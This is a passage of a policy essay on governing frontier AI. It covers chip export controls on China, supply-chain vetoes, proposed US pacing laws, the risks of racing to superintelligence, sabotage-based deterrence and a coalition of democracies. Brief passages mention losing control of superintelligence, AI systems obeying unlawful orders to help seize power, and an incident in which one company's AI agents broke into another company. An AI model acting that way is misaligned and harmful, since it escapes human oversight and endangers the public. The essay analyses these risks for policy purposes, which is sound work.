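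That unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each value it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit values, so it scores about 15,800 and the limit is roughly 750 H100s. The illustrative training run would take nearly 13 years on that many chips. A Chinese company might still rent smaller numbers of chips in several unconnected data centres, which would be useful for experiments and for running finished models.

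The rule can apply to chips already installed outside the United States. A foreign data centre needs authorisation if it starts renting more than the permitted amount to Chinese companies. Those already doing so have 90 days to get a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, unless they are for companies headquartered in the United States. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates faces a similar requirement. It is too early to know how well the rule works, because it is only weeks old and the 90 days have not ended. Much will depend on whether data centres check who their customers really are.

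China's own production is growing but remains small. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and the figure could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. But Nvidia's output is growing very fast, so a small percentage of it can still be a large number of chips. If Nvidia produced the equivalent of ten million H100s in a year, 4 per cent of that would be 400,000, or eight times the number in the illustrative training run. With domestic chips alone, China may therefore remain well behind the frontier but still be able to train models that other governments would want to regulate.

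### China's counter-lever

China has already used rare earths against American export controls. In September 2025 the United States extended its restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China announced sweeping controls on rare earths the following month, and both governments then suspended their measures as part of a trade truce, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Tariffs were also part of the bargaining, so China's controls were not the only reason Washington suspended its new restrictions.

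The truce now runs until 10 January 2027. China's commerce ministry has threatened unspecified countermeasures over the data-centre rule. An analyst quoted by CNA thinks the Match Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, would cross a "pretty big red line" for Beijing.

A Chinese rare-earth embargo would hurt coalition members that refuse to sell China chips, so it threatens their willingness to withhold chips more than their ability to do so. The harm would also fall unevenly. A Japanese carmaker that can't get magnets has little reason to care who leads in AI, and it can complain to a government whose help the coalition needs. Stockpiles would limit the harm at first, and each new threat gives other countries more reason to build refineries. The US-led Pax Silica initiative aims partly to reduce dependence on China for rare earths. China would also be vulnerable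 in a wider trade war over technology. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the supply of semiconductors.

### Who holds a veto

If a chip-based regime fails without a state, that state has a veto and is a necessary member as defined earlier. Chip production needs every step, so the Netherlands, Taiwan and several others could each halt much of it. That power alone doesn't give them a veto, because a coalition can stop an outsider from making its own chips by withholding just one irreplaceable step, as long as every supplier of that step refuses to sell.

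The Dutch and Japanese chokepoints partly back each other up. If the Netherlands started selling EUV machines to China, Chinese fabs would still need photoresists and inspection tools designed for EUV, which come almost entirely from Japan, and they would need years to get the machines working well. If Japan left the coalition and the Netherlands stayed, China could get the photoresists and inspection tools but not the machines. Either country could probably cover for the other for some time, so neither has a clear veto alone. If both left, the coalition would lose its strongest control on chipmaking and would have to rely on American equipment and foreign memory.

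The United States has a veto because its companies design most of the chips that an outsider would want to buy and own most of those already in use. Taiwan also has one as long as TSMC makes nearly all of the best chips. If TSMC manufactured Chinese designs, China would not need advanced fabs of its own. Washington could retaliate, since TSMC depends on American equipment. The November rule also tightens the licensing of advanced chips that foreign fabs make for unapproved designers. These measures discourage Taiwan from leaving the regime, but the regime would still be seriously weakened if it did.

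If Huawei's output depends on foreign high-bandwidth memory as much as Epoch AI thinks, South Korea could help China sooner by selling memory freely than the Netherlands could by selling EUV machines, because Huawei can use memory as soon as it arrives. Micron's refusal to sell would make little difference if SK Hynix and Samsung were both selling. That gives South Korea something close to a veto over withholding memory from China until China makes enough of its own.

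Countries that control no chokepoint can still weaken the regime by letting chips pass through their territory. Malaysia and Singapore don't have to be full members of a coalition, but someone has to check what happens to the servers they import. China can't block a policy of denying it new chips, although it can make the policy expensive.

### What chip controls cannot reach

Chips already in China will keep working for years. The November rule gives some control over chips installed in Malaysia or Brazil because their owners want to buy more, but a Chinese government that expects to receive no more has little reason to comply. Controlling the chips already in China would require either its consent or much more serious coercion.

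Research is even harder to contain. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, argues that compute is easier to control than algorithms and know-how because it is physical and has a narrow supply chain. She also reports that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of capability about every eight months. At that rate, a system that takes 80,000 chips to train today would take 10,000 in two years. Chip controls can therefore keep an outsider behind the advancing frontier for longer than they can keep that outsider from reaching a fixed, dangerous level of capability.

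Chip controls also cannot prevent the use of published model weights, since using them takes no training run. The United States created an export control on some model weights in January 2025, but never enforced it, and the November rule formally abolished it. The control would not have restricted weights that developers had already published.

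## The United States alone

Most frontier AI companies are American, so the simplest proposal is for the US government to regulate them without waiting for other countries. This would be enough only if four things are true.

1. Most frontier developers are under US jurisdiction.
2. The American lead is long enough to achieve the goal.
3. The United States can deny its rivals the means to catch up.
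4. The US government would bind its own companies.

The first premise is correct, but how much "most" helps depends on the goal. American testing rules would cover a large part of the world's AI use, but not the models that Chinese companies run for their own customers. They would do even less to keep weapons knowledge from terrorists, who can download an open-weight model from another country. Pacing development looks more promising, as long as outsiders are far enough behind.

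Pacing therefore depends heavily on the second premise. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei believes American frontier companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A lead of that size leaves room for a delay of two or three months but not a halt lasting years.

The third premise is false if "alone" means without help, because the chip controls depend on Dutch, Japanese and Taiwanese suppliers. The controls also tend to expand. The Biden administration began by restricting a narrow range of products and within about two years was regulating exports of advanced chips to the whole world, as the policy researcher Dean Ball points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Building the best models doesn't guarantee that other countries will use them, writes Christina Knight, a former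 adviser at the US AI Safety Institute, in *Why U.S. Leadership in AI Necessitates Global Collaboration* (2025). She thinks America can stay ahead only by working with allies on their regulations and on international standards.

### What binds American companies now

The fourth premise is about political will, and so far the US government has relied mostly on voluntary commitments from companies. In September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The accord is voluntary and focuses on measures such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. A company could ignore it without breaking the law. The accord leaves open later regulation, but Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

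California, New York and Illinois have frontier AI safety laws, which mainly require transparency. The federal government also has some power under existing law. For example, export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. But no federal statute lets an official stop a training run because it is dangerous.

Amodei proposed such a law on 30 November. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the law's five principles.

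- Developers would assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as when they release it. They would also have to report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
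- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, much as banks admit supervisors.
- The wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help to build its successor would apply only to much more capable models. An agency could extend it, and safety work would be exempt.
- Regulators could stop developers from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds until safety had improved to match. Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute, but he doesn't propose specific thresholds.

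The waiting period targets full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement. Amodei says today's systems can't do this but may be able to soon. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would give people time to study each model before it helped to create another. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It has also postponed the main stage of training for its next model from November to January, and may postpone it again if its security and safety work isn't ready. A company can slow down voluntarily, as Anthropic has, but its competitors don't have to follow.

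OpenAI's blueprint *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) would give the government less power than Amodei's plan, which would let it set the pace of development. The most capable models would have to undergo a federal evaluation before public release, but the evaluators could only recommend changes. If they missed their deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Independent assessors would also periodically review powerful internal systems and progress towards recursive self-improvement. These powers to inspect and advise wouldn't let the government control how fast development proceeds.

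The two companies also disagree about state laws. OpenAI wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks, while Amodei wants a federal minimum that states can exceed. He would keep companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they complied with the rules.

The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of Amodei's plan but worries that companies could satisfy the requirements on paper without becoming much safer. He says Anthropic already wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and another that it treats as the real one. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that the plan tries to make AI trustworthy but not the regulators. He also thinks the rules would protect companies that can afford large legal teams.

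### Congress after the midterms

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of the 100 in the Senate in November's elections. The morning after the vote, Hashim wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. The new Congress meets in January.

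Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans even for a bill that Trump is willing to sign. Overriding his veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, including about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. The administration has opposed binding safety rules for AI. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* says that many proposals may not become law before the 2028 elections, but that bipartisan measures such as chip export controls have better odds.

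The FRONTIER Act may be the best test of whether Congress will let the government stop a developer. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in June, and it has 11 co-sponsors from both parties. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that, under the bill, the commerce secretary could issue an emergency order suspending the development, release or internal use of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". Such an order might have been useful during the Hugging Face attack, but it would be less useful for pacing, which restrains developers before a catastrophe is imminent.

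Two Republican senators, Ted Cruz and John Thune, were negotiating another safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar in September, LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Some federal law therefore seems possible, but a law as strong as Amodei's proposal would probably need Trump to change his mind.

Any law would also need a capable agency to enforce it, because a regulator must be able to evaluate a model to decide sensibly whether to block it. Amodei gives the example of the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) predicts that Congress will ask how recent changes in leadership and staff have affected the agency's capacity and independence.

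### Domestic rules first

Ball thinks the United States should concentrate on domestic rules that other countries could adopt later, even though AI may one day need a global system. In 2025 he saw no path to such a system, because relations between the United States and China were poor and international institutions were weakening. He also doubted that anyone could police the use of AI worldwide without surveillance that would violate countries' sovereignty. He argues that the United States will be better placed to seize any opportunity for cooperation if it already has a system that works.

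His preferred system would be voluntary. The government would license private organisations to certify developers and audit them every year, and certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. This might encourage good safety practices, but it is poorly suited to controlling the pace of development because the company most determined to race could decline to join.

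Ball argues for starting with domestic rules but doesn't claim they would be sufficient. He says that governance should aim for "a modicum of order" and that absolute control of AI development is probably unachievable. His claim that there is no path to cooperation looks too strong now that the United States and China have agreed to hold a regular dialogue. But he has a good point about preparation, because a government that has never inspected its own AI companies will find it hard to design inspections for another country's.

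### Reaching superintelligence first

Domestic regulation leaves developers in other countries free to catch up. A more ambitious plan is for the United States to build superintelligence before anyone else does. Superintelligence means AI that vastly exceeds human abilities in nearly every kind of thinking. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage. That year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The programme would aim to build artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that matches people across most kinds of work.

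If the plan worked, the United States could force other countries to accept its rules, so it would be enough on its own to impose testing, pacing or a halt. It would also have achieved the domination that the fifth goal is meant to prevent.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the beliefs behind this plan are also reasons to reject it. The first belief is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. The advantage would have to arrive suddenly, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. It would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, since it would not be decisive against a country that could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. The second belief is that states are rational, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence could do.

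If the Chinese government believes the same things, it would see an American project as a threat to China's survival and have a strong reason to stop it before it succeeded. China might use cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres, gambling that the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of such an attack.

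If China did not realise how important superintelligence is, it would not be racing to build it, and the main reason for an American race would disappear. The United States might try to hide its project, but the construction work, electricity use and movements of researchers would be hard to conceal. If China held back because it thought it could win, the race would be very close, and the United States would lack the comfortable lead that was supposed to give it time for safety.

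Espionage makes the problem worse. The original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union, and Chinese spies might steal an American model's weights. Theft would shrink the American lead, but security good enough to prevent it would give China more reason to attack.

Even if the United States avoided a war, it might lose control of the AI it built. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely this is, but they argue that the belief in a decisive advantage makes it more likely and more harmful. A system that could defeat every other country's armed forces could also defeat those of the United States. The sudden progress needed to produce such a system would leave little time to check that methods of controlling weaker systems still worked on it.

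### Whether restraint is rational

Katzke and Futerman argue against the view that each state has to race because the other will. They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other is restrained too. In their example, each side gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is more than 1/9, so even a fairly unreliable rival would be worth trusting. This threshold depends heavily on the value of winning alone. If that value is 9 instead of 2, p has to be more than 1/2. If it is 12, racing is better whatever the rival does, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

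The disagreement is therefore largely about how good it would be to win alone. Someone who expects the winner to control its superintelligence and keep its political system will value winning highly. Katzke and Futerman value it much less because they think it would probably bring war, loss of control or the end of democracy. They also assume that states care above all about survival, and a government that wanted to rule the world would find winning more attractive.

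Another example shows why danger alone doesn't produce restraint. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, but a 20 per cent chance of an equally bad outcome if it leaves development to China. A government that puts survival first will build. If an agreement could reduce the second risk to 5 per cent, the same government would choose not to build, even though it would be just as selfish and just as worried about AI as before.

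Katzke and Futerman are too optimistic about how easily states could check such an agreement. They expect states to be able to tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI, and the project to be separate from the rest of the economy. In 2026, however, the same companies use the same data centres to serve ordinary customers and to develop the systems that might lead to superintelligence. An inspector could probably count the chips in a large data centre, but would need to know much more to tell which of the work done on them was forbidden.

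Katzke and Futerman's argument also applies only to people who accept the beliefs behind the race. As they acknowledge, someone who expects AI to improve American military power gradually can support competition with China without expecting either a decisive victory or a desperate Chinese attack. But gradual progress gives China time to respond, which undermines the claim that the first country to build superintelligence could impose its rules on everyone else.

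### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a theory of deterrence based on the threat of attack. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other even after being attacked. Under their theory, no state would make an aggressive bid for AI dominance, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals might start by spying on the project and secretly corrupting its training runs, then attack its power supplies or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres.

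If the theory is right, the United States can't win the race alone, because other powers can stop it. Deterrence would also impose a crude limit on AI development without a treaty or a coalition. But the powers would not have agreed on the limit, so each would have to guess what the others would tolerate.

One of the theory's main weaknesses is that there may be no obvious moment when ordinary AI research becomes a bid for dominance, whereas a nuclear explosion is unmistakable. A state may act too late if it waits for proof, or attack a harmless project if it acts on suspicion. Better intelligence would help with both problems, although a breakthrough in algorithms is much harder to detect than a new data centre.

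Sabotage may also fail to do enough damage. On the earlier estimates, the United States has the equivalent of roughly 12 million H100 chips, and the illustrative training run would need about 0.4 per cent of them. A superintelligence project might need far more, but it could still move to other data centres after an attack, and copies of the weights would probably survive. Repeated sabotage might delay the project for months without stopping it, and the victim would have good reason to improve its defences and hide its next attempt better.

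It is also unclear whether a state would carry out the more drastic threats. Mutual assured AI malfunction requires a state to strike first, perhaps against a nuclear power, to prevent something that hasn't happened yet, whereas mutual assured destruction deters an attack by threatening retaliation. The United States seriously discussed attacking the Soviet nuclear programme in the 1940s and the Chinese one in the 1960s, but decided against it both times. Those cases suggest that governments sometimes accept a dangerous rival because stopping it looks worse. Covert sabotage is more plausible because it carries less risk of war, but it is also the option most likely to cause only a delay.

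These objections make it less certain that China would stop an American project, but the project would still be dangerous, because a confused threat can start a war, particularly if each government misjudges what the other will do.

### Unchecked power at home

Even if the United States reached superintelligence first, avoided war and kept control of the system, someone would still have to give the system its instructions. Katzke and Futerman warn that whoever does so, whether a company, a project leader or part of the national security establishment, could gain the same advantage over the rest of the country that the country had gained over the world. A coup normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse, but AI systems that obeyed every order could make their cooperation unnecessary.

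Supporters of a national project can reply that somebody will control superintelligence and that a single authority has practical advantages. It can stop a dangerous training run without the agreement of several governments. A coalition whose members could veto each other might take weeks to agree on a response to an emergency that lasted hours. A single authority can also give fewer people access to the weights, which makes theft less likely.

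The advantage in secrecy is limited, because a government can guard its weights and still be unable to hide the whole project. Gathering the project in one heavily guarded place would also make it easier to attack. Secrecy meant to keep out foreign spies may also exclude journalists, judges and most members of Congress.

The argument from speed has a similar drawback. The US government as a whole isn't especially fast, and has so far failed to pass a frontier AI law. The president can act quickly, but mostly in areas where Congress and the courts do little to restrain him. Trump already has considerable informal influence over the industry. According to Lau and colleagues, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November, Trump lobbied the board and the company reinstated him 11 days after the resignation. Control of superintelligence would give a president far more influence.

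Some safeguards might preserve most of the speed. Congress could let the president order an immediate halt but require wider approval to resume training or to use the system against anyone. Developers could also train the system to refuse unlawful orders, as soldiers should. Katzke and Futerman think such a system would have to place constitutional principles above its operators' instructions. They doubt that a hurried, secret project would allow enough time or public scrutiny to get this right. Foreign governments would also worry that even a president who obeyed every American law would not be accountable to them.

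## A coalition of democracies

The United States depends on its allies to keep advanced chips from China, and the allies have little say over the American companies that use those chips. A coalition of democracies would secure the allies' help in restricting chips and give them more say over those companies. In June 2026, Amodei argued for such a coalition in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

He thinks that within a year or two AI may amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". A government with 100 million such workers could put 10 million on military strategy and 10 million on making drones, and still have 80 million left. An opponent whose AI was three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. He also fears that AI could make dictatorship permanent. He therefore wants the most powerful countries to be democracies, or at least to have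 strong protections against AI-driven repression. The members of his coalition would do the following.

- They would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with each other and deny both to adversaries.
- They would adopt compatible rules for testing models, and their police and intelligence agencies would work together against misuse, such as terrorists' attempts to build biological weapons.
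- They would defend each other, with joint production of cyberdefences and drones, computing power for classified work and shared intelligence.
- They would reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it at home. Amodei's suggestions for the United States include banning fully autonomous weapons from law enforcement and stopping the government from buying citizens' data in bulk to analyse it.
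- They would share the economic benefits, for example by approving AI-designed drugs faster, and help each other cope with job losses.

Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. Less like-minded countries could join later if they met the standards, and the benefits of membership are meant to attract them. Amodei thinks that even if some never joined, democracies would still be best placed to "contain and outcompete" repressive governments. He has two aims, safer AI and victory for democracies, and a policy that serves one may not serve the other.

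In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed three steps, the second of which is coordination among democracies. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, bearing in mind that compliance is hard to verify. The steps needn't happen strictly in that order.

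The second step would need government support, because companies that agree to slow down together may be breaking competition law. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety research, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. But according to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he accepts that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead allows.

### Who is making the case

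The idea is older than Amodei's essay. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) called on the United States to start working very hard with its allies to secure a democratic advantage in frontier AI. Eric Schmidt, one of its four authors, later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*. Amodei thanks two of the others, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jason Matheny, for commenting on his June essay. Some supporters of a democratic coalition therefore read each other's drafts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it separately.

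Amodei's company would also benefit. Export controls hold back its Chinese competitors, and Anthropic has published a paper crediting the controls with protecting the democracies' lead in compute. The Decoder reports that the company filed a draft for a stock-market listing in early June. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that by September Anthropic had made a profit for two consecutive quarters and was claiming a potential market of $30 trillion. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that rules to pace AI would crush start-ups and protect Anthropic, and adds that the company is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years to be one of its evaluators.

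The complaint about start-ups is weak if the rules apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The conflict of interest is a better reason to be cautious about Amodei's claims that are hard to check, such as how dangerous a Chinese lead would be, but it doesn't settle whether the coalition would work. Much of the plan would also restrict Anthropic, which would have to submit its models to a regulator that could block them.

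### What the allies would contribute

The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank headed by Cuéllar, has published the most detailed account of what other democracies could add. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that the United States cannot build the world's AI infrastructure alone, mainly because it is running short of power and of places willing to accept data centres.

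The allies have very little compute to offer now. The European Union has less than 5 per cent of the world's high-performance AI compute. All the major AI data centres reported in Europe seem to have less computing power combined than the one Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea have no publicly known large concentrations of AI chips.

The United States, its allies and India together generate nearly three times as much electricity as the United States alone, while China generates nearly two and a half times as much. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe the coalition as well ahead of China, but on these rounded figures the margin is about a fifth. Without India, the coalition would be roughly level with China. China also has more than enough power for every chip it can plausibly make, so extra electricity would help the coalition build more but would not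 hold China back.

The allies could also provide capital. European public companies are worth about $18 trillion, and Norway's sovereign wealth fund is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's. The allies have sites for data centres too, with hydroelectric power in Canada, a cool climate in northern Europe and plenty of sun in Australia.

How quickly a country can get a data centre running matters more than any of these. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. In the United States, it would be worth about $10 billion over its lifetime. A one-year delay would reduce that by $543 million, and doubling electricity prices would reduce it by $441 million. They estimate that a typical project takes 22 months in the United Arab Emirates and 24 in the United States, and that Germany is the slowest of the ten. They call the results tentative because companies keep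 much of the relevant data private.

The Emirates move fast but are not a democracy, so they fit awkwardly in a coalition of democracies. Phillips-Robins and colleagues would have the coalition work with the Gulf monarchies but not rely on them, because these states have close ties to China, want to use AI for surveillance and are in a dangerous region. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain.

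Phillips-Robins and colleagues say the aim is to keep most AI infrastructure in democracies without speeding up the buildout overall. But if a dozen governments cut their approval times, companies would probably build more in total. That could help democracies stay ahead of China while making it harder to pace development.

### Control of the supply chain

A coalition that includes the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would hold nearly every chokepoint except refined rare earths. This is the strongest part of the argument for a coalition of democracies, because it means the coalition can do much more than the United States alone.

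Taiwan could be difficult to include. Most governments don't recognise it as a state, and Beijing would treat its formal admission to a security alliance as a serious provocation. Taiwan could more easily take part in the informal "loose network" that Phillips-Robins and colleagues have in mind.

Being a democracy is also a poor guide to whether a country matters for chip controls. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates may be more useful to an embargo than many European democracies, because Chinese companies might get access to chips through trading hubs or data centres there. A coalition that admitted only liberal democracies would have to secure the two countries' help from outside, with incentives or threats.

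### Agreement on rules

Almost all the frontier developers in democratic countries are American, so the other members could agree on strict rules among themselves and barely affect frontier development. If five members wanted developers to wait 90 days before using each powerful new model to help build its successor, and the sixth, home to nearly all the developers, wanted no wait, in practice there would be none. The coalition would therefore be about as strict on pacing as the US government. Kumari reports that Trump has rejected calls to slow down on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins".

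If the United States did adopt binding rules, its allies could make them more effective by adopting the same ones. A developer that disliked American law would then have few attractive places to go, because it would still need large data centres and wealthy customers. Companies could also comply with one set of tests instead of several. But the allies disagree about how much to regulate. The European Union already has binding rules for developers of general-purpose models, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues criticise it for concentrating on regulating American companies instead of helping European ones grow.

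In principle, the allies could put pressure on Washington. American companies need Taiwanese factories, which need Dutch machines, so they would take seriously a threat to withhold either. Amodei's first principle would remove that threat because members would promise to share chips and equipment freely. It would also leave the allies with little protection if a US government used its AI to dominate them.

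Hosting data centres might give allies back some influence, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare to that of OPEC's oil exporters. They think the hosts of even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute could do real damage if they could credibly threaten to take it offline. Hosts can also inspect the buildings and set conditions for using them. But each new host could weaken governance by offering looser conditions to attract business.

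Democracies can agree on general principles more easily than on whether to slow AI down. On 10 November the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) described the risks of frontier models as "inherently global" and said that no state, company or international organisation could manage them alone. Governments on either side of the disagreement about slowing AI down can accept that statement.

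### The reaction of those left out

Denying chips to a country slows it down, but may also make it try harder. Exclusion gains time only if the slowdown outweighs the extra effort. Suppose an outsider would normally need 12 months to reach some level of capability, and losing access to foreign chips halves its pace, so it needs 24. If the embargo also leads its government to spend more, and this makes progress under the embargo 50 per cent faster, the outsider needs 16 months and the coalition still gains four. The extra effort would have to double the outsider's pace under the embargo to cancel the benefit completely.

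In the short run the coalition probably comes out ahead, because an outsider cannot quickly build machines that took other countries decades to develop, however much it spends. Over ten years the balance could change, because the embargo loses force as the outsider learns to make its own equipment, and its new industry will remain even if the coalition lifts the embargo. China's reluctance to accept Nvidia's H200s shows that its government is willing to give up some computing power now to become less dependent later.

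The months a coalition gains matter, but so does China's reaction. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what China would do if America gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. Katzke and Futerman's argument about an American race for superintelligence also applies to a coalition, since China has as much to fear from a group of rivals as from one.

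Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a big lead would improve safety, because democracies will feel more pressure to neglect safety in a closer race. They also think authoritarian governments are more accident-prone because officials hide bad news, as they did before Chernobyl. Both claims are plausible, but together they create a problem for the plan. A larger lead relieves the pressure on American developers but increases it on Chinese ones, who have further to catch up. If the Chinese government is more likely to make reckless decisions about AI, democracies should be especially careful about giving it a reason to hurry.

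The proposal's wording may itself do some damage. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci doubts that China will negotiate with people who call it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". He would rather start from what both sides stand to lose, as American and Soviet negotiators did in the Cold War arms talks. Chinese state media reacted much as he would predict. The Global Times called the September essay an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

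Excluding China has not ended cooperation with it, however. In November, the United States was tightening its chip controls while preparing to discuss AI safety with China. The two governments may be able to keep trade disputes and safety talks separate, as long as neither thinks the other is about to win.

### Dangers that cross the border

Most frontier AI is developed inside the proposed coalition, so at present many of the risks would start there. In the Hugging Face attack, one American company's agents broke into another American company. Good rules covering only the United States, or only democracies, could have helped to prevent that whatever China did.

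Dangers that start outside the coalition are harder to control. The coalition could ban its companies from hosting a dangerous Chinese open-weight model, but copies would still circulate. Joint defences would help against cyberattacks, but less against a new disease, where Amodei himself says attackers have a strong advantage.

A coalition of democracies could impose common tests on most frontier models, but not on Chinese ones. If Washington agreed, the coalition could also set the pace of development for as long as its lead lasted. It could not enforce a lasting halt on China, which already has enough chips to exceed the agreed limit. Keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists would require the cooperation of every country where developers publish strong models.

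### Ryan's case for wider institutions

The Toda Peace Institute published Ryan's critique in the same month as Amodei's June essay. Ryan concludes too quickly that global risks need global governance, but his more specific objections about verification and legitimacy are harder to answer.

Ryan points out that Amodei repeatedly compares AI to nuclear weapons but ignores how governments dealt with them. Governments formed alliances, but they also agreed to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, both designed for rivals as well as friends. A coalition of democracies would have inspectors in countries whose governments already trust each other, but none in China. It would also impose rules on developing countries that had no part in writing them. Many of these countries have weak cyberdefences and hospitals that could not cope with an engineered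 epidemic, yet Amodei's essay mentions them only as recipients of benefits. Ryan thinks democracies would undermine their own authority by making rules this way.

Ryan acknowledges that the history of the Biological Weapons Convention poses a difficulty for his position. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system for the convention, but the effort collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. Ryan takes this as a reason to start designing verification for AI early. He wants the UN General Assembly to begin this work, with the most vulnerable countries playing a central role in setting standards. An international body would eventually certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

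The best reply to Ryan is that democracies can start sooner and the rest of the world can join later. The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded 12 years after the first atomic bombs, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature 11 years after that. The treaty was worth having even though China and France, which both had nuclear weapons, stayed out until 1992. If AI is moving as fast as Amodei says, there is no time to wait for an agreement that satisfies every government. Meanwhile, democracies could learn to inspect AI companies by practising on each other's, and would then have a tested method to offer China.

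That reply answers the objection about timing better than the one about verification. The Soviet Union, the main rival of the United States, helped write the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A comparable agreement on AI would include China from the beginning. Methods that work among allies may also be useless between rivals. For example, a Chinese developer is unlikely to admit an American as an embedded evaluator. Meanwhile, the coalition would depend on spies and satellites to estimate how far behind China was, and could easily get it wrong.

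How much legitimacy matters depends on the goal. Democracies could control how fast their own companies develop AI without asking Indonesia or Nigeria. But they would need such countries' help to catch smugglers or to stop local criminals from misusing open-weight models, and governments that feel excluded have less reason to help. Those governments could also turn to the World AI Cooperation Organization that China is promoting.

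### Pax Silica, the coalition that exists

The United States already leads a coalition on AI, Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) lists Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel as the partners that signed its founding declaration. KBS World's *Pax Silica* adds Britain and reports that the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended the summit but did not sign.

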